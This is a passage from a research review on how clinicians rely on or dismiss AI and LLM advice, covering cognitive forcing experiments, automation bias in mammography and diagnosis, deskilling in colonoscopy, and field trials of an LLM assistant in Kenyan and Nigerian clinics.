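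The clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and they found the work less demanding. Accuracy rose from 62.5% without AICare to 72.5% with it, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The researchers measured accuracy in only eight of the clinicians, all in nephrology, with five patients each. These eight made 29 right decisions out of 40 with AICare and 25 out of 40 without it. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit or rule out a modest harm.

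The rise in confidence is therefore hard to interpret. It would be welcome if accuracy also improved, but if it didn't, clinicians became surer of decisions that were no better, and surer doctors may check less. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to clinicians being able to check the AI's reasons against the patient's results. Screen recordings from 12 participants fit this explanation better for senior clinicians than for junior ones. The nine seniors inspected points on the risk chart more than three times as often as the three juniors. Some clinicians caught mistakes. One noticed that the summary listed a digestive disease as a risk factor although the record showed that the patient didn't have one.

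### Making the doctor think first

Cognitive forcing is a way to make people think before they accept an answer. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from those fields. Software that gives AI advice can require the user to answer first, delay the advice, or show it only on request.

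Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three alternatives to showing AI advice immediately, using 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

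| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have made less use of right advice. The table implies that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore gained 19 points on wrong advice and lost about 5 on right advice. If q is the share of advice that is right, and people react in the same way at any q, forcing pays when

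19(1 − q) > 5q, or q < 0.79.

This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that forcing people to think about every case becomes less worthwhile as AI gets more accurate.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least. The benefit went mostly to people who said they enjoyed thinking hard.

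Studies with clinicians have been less encouraging. Three of them compared a required first answer with showing the AI's advice from the start:

| Study and task | AI's advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays of dogs | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 85% | 82% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds when the AI was always wrong | 65% | 52% |

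The last row comes from Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. When all the advice was wrong, the group that gave an answer before seeing the AI's did worse than the other group, even though answering first should have helped most at that point. Across all 40 recordings, the two groups did not differ significantly.

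The unaided answers of participants who answered first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they abandoned right answers because of the AI. They may have done so because Schlicker and colleagues had told all participants that the AI was 96% accurate. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and believes this figure should expect the AI to be right in 86% of their disagreements, if the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. Changing the answer is then reasonable, and thinking harder about the heart sound won't show the doctor that the figure is out of date. Only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

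The experiment used recordings without a patient, and the sound in the last ten did not match the picture on the screen, which may have confused participants. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a larger experiment, with 373 participants, that had a similar result. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

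Requiring clinicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's can also add time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added about a minute per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to a minute and a half and was significant. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time.

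Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Software could, for example, ask for a first answer only when its confidence is low or a mistake would be dangerous. If that were one case in five, the added time would fall to four minutes a day. The traffic lights in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* are a milder version, since they direct attention to doubtful advice without requiring the doctor to do anything. Selective forcing would still miss the cases in which the AI is wrong but its confidence is high, and it cannot help a doctor who has no first answer.

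## Following wrong advice, dismissing right advice, and losing skill

Forming an answer before seeing the AI's advice protects a doctor against wrong advice only if that answer is good, and regular use of AI may weaken the doctor's ability to produce one. Overreliance and underreliance each happen within a single decision, while loss of skill takes longer and makes both mistakes harder to avoid. The three problems have different causes, so a remedy for one can make another worse.

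### Wrong advice that doctors follow

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

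The 37-point gap may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes any benefit from correct ones. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. If these radiologists would have scored 70% unaided, for example, correct suggestions raised their score by 12 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 25.

In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked less often and for less time. This suggests that some of these mistakes may happen before the reader has weighed the advice, because a reader who sees no warning searches the image less. A better explanation of the advice would do little to change that.

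Qazi and colleagues' first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

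*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that increased during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The recommended diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and the recommendation cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

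Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages cover all six cases, although the planted errors affected only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by 23 to 28 points in the cases where it appeared. The effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

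*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors abandon a bad AI system once they see how its patients fare. Its two online experiments involved 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

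The labels made no difference to a patient's chance of recovery, with or without the drug. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, participants rated how well the drug worked, from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally well for all | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
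| Gave it to "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The ratings are almost the same in both columns, so the participants had learned very little about the drug from the outcomes of 60 patients. But the labels changed the ratings by about 20 points.

The participants' decisions helped hide the mistake. When the drug worked, a typical participant gave it to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 other patients. About 19 of those labelled highly sensitive then recovered, compared with 14 of the others. The labels seemed accurate, but only because more of the patients labelled highly sensitive had received the drug. To discover this, a participant had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, and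 most had left only about three patients in that group untreated. A hospital that treats patients according to a risk score can get the same false confirmation.

Vinas and colleagues also suggest that it was sensible for participants to defer to the labels at first, because they knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons do not explain why participants still rated a useless drug so highly after 60 patients. Real doctors know more about each patient, but they wait longer for the outcome and often never learn it.

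Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial published in January 2026, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A program trained to tell the notes apart did barely better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatments. The researchers conclude that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if its suggestions mostly matched what they would have done anyway.

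### Right advice that doctors dismiss

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023), professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. According to the researchers, the predictions did not help because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image.

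These errors do the most damage when the radiologist and the AI disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of such patients have pneumonia (odds of 1 to 9), and that the AI's prediction multiplies those odds by 16 and already accounts for everything the radiologist can see. The probability of pneumonia is then 16 / (16 + 9) = 64%, whatever the radiologist's impression.

A radiologist who treats that impression as separate evidence multiplies the odds again, by 3 if the image looks suspicious and by 1/3 if it doesn't. If the radiologist also gives the AI's result half its proper weight, that result multiplies the odds by √16 = 4 instead of 16.

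| Estimated probability of pneumonia | Image looks suspicious to the radiologist | Image looks normal to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 64% |
| Treats the two readings as independent | 84% | 37% |
| Also gives the AI half its weight | 57% | 13% |

When the AI flags pneumonia and the radiologist also suspects it, the two errors nearly cancel out. When the radiologist doubts it, both errors shift the conclusion towards the radiologist's own view, so a likely pneumonia seems unlikely. In practice, radiologists often have information that the AI lacks, so their view deserves some weight, but less than a fully independent opinion would.

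*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people learn from AI recommendations, found that people similarly neglected the AI. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. Some underreliance may therefore come from underestimating the AI's accuracy, which doctors could correct with experience.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

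The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Follow-up scans provide a partial check. After radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect, radiologist and software agreed that there was no clot in 54% of scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but clots can also dissolve within weeks of treatment, and doctors do not rescan every patient.

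A common explanation for underreliance is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice because it comes from a machine. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Recent evidence on doctors gives this explanation less support. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings of the advice but not their use of it.

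A doctor who discounts an AI's advice may do the same with advice from people. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger showed in 2000 that people give other people's advice too little weight, perhaps because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If doctors discount AI because they discount advice in general, changing their attitudes to AI would achieve little.

Reputation may matter more. In an experiment reported by Medical Economics (2025), 276 clinicians rated a colleague as less skilled and less competent if the colleague appeared to use generative AI for a treatment decision, especially if the AI seemed to be making the decision. Using AI only to verify a decision reduced the penalty but did not remove it. This penalty gives doctors a motive to reject right advice, but the experiment measured only what colleagues think, so it does not show that doctors do this.

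Some rejected advice is also correct in principle but impractical. An LLM can list every test and referral that a textbook recommends, but a doctor has to fit care into a short visit and a limited budget. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that nine primary care physicians often adopted only parts of the AI's recommendations. An experiment that scores every omitted test as underreliance would therefore count some good judgement as a mistake.

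Doctors can also miss right advice because they never open the software. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, an assistant built on several LLMs. The study included 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a hospital's emergency department, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

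Within a shift, each additional hour lowered the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. If a doctor used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, that would fall to 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but use may also fall because the department gets busier or because doctors already know the patients and have less to ask. Fatigue within a shift can't easily explain the decline over four weeks. It seems more likely that the novelty faded or that doctors decided the software wasn't worth the time. They kept using it selectively, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

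Doctors do not have to open the software to see an alert that appears automatically, but they can ignore it, as clinicians in Kenya did with many of their alerts (see the next section).

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Software that marks suspicious growths on the screen can raise this rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it.

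In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres, which had introduced it at the end of 2021 and afterwards used it for some examinations but not others. They compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

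Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to depend on the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. Their study cannot prove this because it had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same months. The patients may have changed. The workload also rose, from 795 examinations to 1,382 including those done with AI, and doctors in a hurry find fewer growths.

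Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved unaided before the software arrived. Either the doctors' own searching had declined so far that the software could not make up for it, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A habit such as waiting for a mark to appear could develop that fast, and might disappear as fast once the software was gone.

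To settle whether using the software erodes doctors' skill, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without it for a year or more, then test them all without it. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026, but the review's case for lost skill still relies on the Polish study. The search was selective and may have missed other studies. Even so, Medical Economics goes too far in describing the loss of skill among these doctors as already documented.

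Even a modest loss of skill would weaken the clinician's check on the AI. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician 75%. A clinician who rejects 10% of the right advice has to catch more than 30% of the wrong advice to beat the AI. If the clinician's accuracy falls to 65%, only the AI is right in 315 of 1,000 cases and only the clinician in 65. At the same 10% rejection rate, the clinician then has to catch more than 48% of the wrong advice, despite having less skill to do so.

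### Never acquiring it

An experienced doctor who has lost a skill may regain it by practising without AI, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned it. The before-and-after comparison in Poland could not have detected this gap in a trainee, because there are no earlier results without AI to compare against.

*Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, describes the worry that trainees who treat LLMs as answer engines will not learn to produce and rank possible diagnoses themselves. Many such warnings come from opinion pieces and surveys. Studies of trainees often cannot separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it. For example, *AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis* compares 72 emergency interns who learned mainly from AI, from textbooks or from both. The study was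 not randomised, so more able or motivated interns may have favoured one method.

The clearest experiment took place in a high school in Turkey, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students mathematics practice sessions in 2023. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with only their books, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. They did even better in practice, and in the exam they did no worse than the students who had practised with only books.

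Learning to diagnose takes years, and patients present problems unlike any school exercise, so the figures will not carry over directly. But the mechanism probably will, since a trainee who reads the AI's diagnosis before thinking of one gets less practice at diagnosing. This is a reason to require trainees to give their own answer first. Requiring a first answer has not made clinicians' decisions more accurate in experiments, but none of those experiments measured what participants learned.

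Some trainees say they already work this way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described forming their own view before asking an LLM to check or extend it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The physicians in Dratsch's and Qazi's studies might have said the same, so these accounts should be checked by testing what trainees can do without the LLM.

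### What experience, training and workload change

Experience protects doctors from wrong advice, though how much depends on the task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 breast cases that GPT-4 Turbo had invented, each with an estimate of the cancer risk. Every resident saw some sensible estimates and some that were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The table compares what they chose to do next with the mammogram ratings from Dratsch's experiment.

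| Who decided | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues)** | | |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| **Choosing the next step (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues)** | | |
| Residents in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

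Wrong estimates hardly affected senior residents, whereas wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists with far more experience in Dratsch's experiment. One likely reason is that the residents read descriptions that already put the findings into words, so they only had to apply what they knew about such findings. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the image itself, where a suggestion can change what a reader sees. Many of the wrong risk estimates were also very far off, which made them easier to spot.

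The junior residents' mistakes would have been dangerous in practice. For cancers, they chose the right next step in 23 of 25 decisions when the estimate was sensible, but in 12 of 25 when it was wrong. They also found it harder than senior residents to tell sensible estimates from wrong ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence was 4 in the sensible estimates and 3 in the wrong ones, compared with 5 and 1 among senior residents. With ten residents in each group, the exact figures mean little, but the difference between the groups is large.

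Experience is specific to a field, so a senior cardiologist with a question about a skin disease is closer to the junior residents than to the senior ones. Doctors ask LLM assistants many questions outside their own field. The nine physicians in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* left their plans unchanged after reading the AI's advice in 22.1% of ordinary primary care cases, but in only 7.5% of specialist cases. In the specialist cases, their adherence to recommended practice doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, correct advice helped physicians who were not radiologists the most. Doctors therefore have the most to gain from good advice when they are outside their own field, where they are also least likely to notice that advice is wrong.

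There is little evidence on training in the use of AI. The planted errors misled Qazi's physicians even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course. Because every physician was trained, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without the course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* suggests that training leaves room for improvement, since accuracy figures and traffic lights raised the scores of physicians who had already had AI training.

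The content of training may matter more than its length. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had engineering students practise with an automated aid for finding faults in a simulated plant. Students who experienced some of the aid's failures during practice later checked its advice more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could fail, but their checks were still incomplete. Medical courses could similarly include cases that the hospital's own system got wrong. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch also recommends teaching users how a system reasons and making sure that they feel accountable for their decisions.

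Workload can lead doctors to miss good advice or to follow wrong advice, depending on how the advice reaches them. If a busy doctor has to open a program and describe the patient, it is quicker to skip the program, and good advice goes unread. When the advice is already on the screen with a button to accept it, pressing the button is quickest, even if the advice is wrong. The emergency department study shows the first effect, but the experiments on wrong advice provide little evidence about the second, because they gave participants only a handful of cases and no waiting patients. Researchers could test the second effect by planting the same errors in simulated shifts and randomly varying how many patients each doctor has to see.

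## What happened when working clinics used these systems

Most experiments on reliance use written cases, with no patients waiting. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an LLM assistant in ordinary consultations. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of Penda's patients and diagnose and prescribe on their own. One officer says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

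### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced the first version of its assistant, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the assistant rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. A clinician who mistakes a serious illness for a cold sees no reason to click. In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with software that checks every visit.

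Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the new version. When the officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends what they have written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of local guidelines and examples of mistakes of different severity. Within about three seconds it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

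| Signal | Meaning | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Open the advice or ignore it |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | Acknowledge the advice before going on |

After a red alert, the officer can still leave the plan as it is. If they change it, the software checks it again.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the written record, without knowing which officers had AI.

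In the main period, which began in March, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who reviewed the visit notes, and took part in the analysis and the writing. The physicians did not know which officers had AI, so they could not easily have favoured it on purpose. A bigger problem is that they saw only the notes. An officer who asked about vomiting but did not record the answer would look careless, and AI Consult prompts officers to record such details. Officers with AI did write longer notes. The physicians also often disagreed about whether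 a visit contained an error (kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29).

The software made little difference until Penda's managers intervened. In the first month, officers with AI left a red alert unresolved in nearly as many visits as officers without it, for whom the software ran in the background without showing its alerts. The AI group made slightly fewer diagnostic and treatment errors that month, but the differences were not statistically significant. Penda then coached officers individually and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors and 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

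The officers may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the software's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but hardly changed in the other group. This is some evidence against the fear that AI erodes skill, although officers may have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts rather than to treat patients better.

Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients gave an answer.

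### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They ran a cluster-randomised trial, randomly assigning each clinical officer, along with all of that officer's patients, to work with or without AI. The trial ran from April to July 2025, again with GPT-4o, and enrolled 103 officers and 9,691 patients.

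The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

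The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the other. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
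| Clinic with healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

In each clinic, AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter. It looks harmful overall only because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. Something similar probably happened in the trial. Differences between officers may also have contributed, because the adjustment gives less weight to a few officers whose treatments failed unusually often.

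The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more. NPR reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

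The notes improved again. The six family physicians on the trial's panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o's wording may explain some of the improvement. The researchers found little change in the particular decisions they examined. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever in the AI group and 79% in the other group, and they diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure about equally often. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

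Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with AI and 17 without. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice, the officer's response to it, and whether that response was justified.

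| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| **All alerts (1,000)** | **195** | **573** | **232** |
| Officer's response justified | 180 | 86 | 18 |

About 92% of the advice was good, but officers followed only 19.5% of all the advice in full. The panel considered 716 of their responses (71.6%) unjustified, and in 701 of those the officer had followed the advice partly or not at all. By the panel's standard, the main problem was underreliance, as in several of the experiments on dismissed advice.

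How serious the problem was depends on what officers did when they partly followed an alert. A red alert appears only when the AI flags something in the record, so the 918 alerts with good advice roughly correspond to cases where the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative AI reliance was 20% counting only full adherence and 78% counting partial adherence as well. An alert can contain several suggestions, and an officer who sends a child to hospital but skips a recommended blood test may have followed the one that mattered most. An officer who orders the test but keeps the child at the clinic is also counted as partly following the alert.

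The panel also knew less about the patient than the officer did. A patient may refuse a test or be unable to pay for it. Some officers in Korom and colleagues' study wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was too late to change the prescription. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Such reasons could justify some of the 206 outright rejections of good advice, but probably not most.

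The officers showed some ability to recognise bad advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the good advice. But they followed about a fifth of each kind in full, and 42 unsafe alerts are too few for a precise comparison. The review also left out green signals, so nobody counted how often an officer's mistaken plan got a green tick, which may reassure the officer.

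A review of the older, button-operated version seems at first to show overreliance. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 uses from July to September 2024. GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and the final note at least partly reflected that advice in 67 of the 115 (58%). But 547 first notes already contained a risk to the patient, and the AI's advice led officers to remove or reduce it in only 118 of these (22%). The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

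That comparison is misleading. The researchers rechecked the most serious harmful cases and found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, and this habit alone would raise the percentage of harmful advice followed and lower the percentage of helpful advice followed.

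### Physicians who examined the same patients

A study in Kano, Nigeria, avoided relying on notes alone. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health workers and 660 patients between January and May 2025. Each patient went through these steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
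3. A physician at the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Patients with relevant symptoms could have laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.
5. The physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing medicines became 2.5 points less common, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

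After the LLM's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one test of each type was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. Patients were no more likely to get the right treatment for any of the three conditions.

Three academic physicians then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers per patient. They judged that the LLM's comments lowered the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics valued the extra treatment the LLM had suggested, perhaps because they knew more about long-term risks. The physicians at the clinic may have had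 reason to doubt that these patients would keep taking the medicine. The 59 cases were also unusual because the researchers had picked patients whose original plan was especially harmful or whose rating had changed a lot.

Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the Penda studies, whose reviewers also judged care from notes. A change that looks like a clear improvement in the record can seem minor to someone who has met the patient.

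Abaluck and colleagues also examined how well the health workers filtered the LLM's advice. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they hardly distinguished between the two. They did better with prescriptions, where they followed 52% of the first kind and 35% of the second, than with tests, where they followed 48% and 45%.

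The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since the physicians missed most of the anaemia too. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect the patient, which may have made them less careful. But the quality of the advice was so mixed that getting people to follow more of it would not have helped much. That might have helped more at Penda, where the panel approved of 92% of the advice in red alerts.

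### Other trials in routine care

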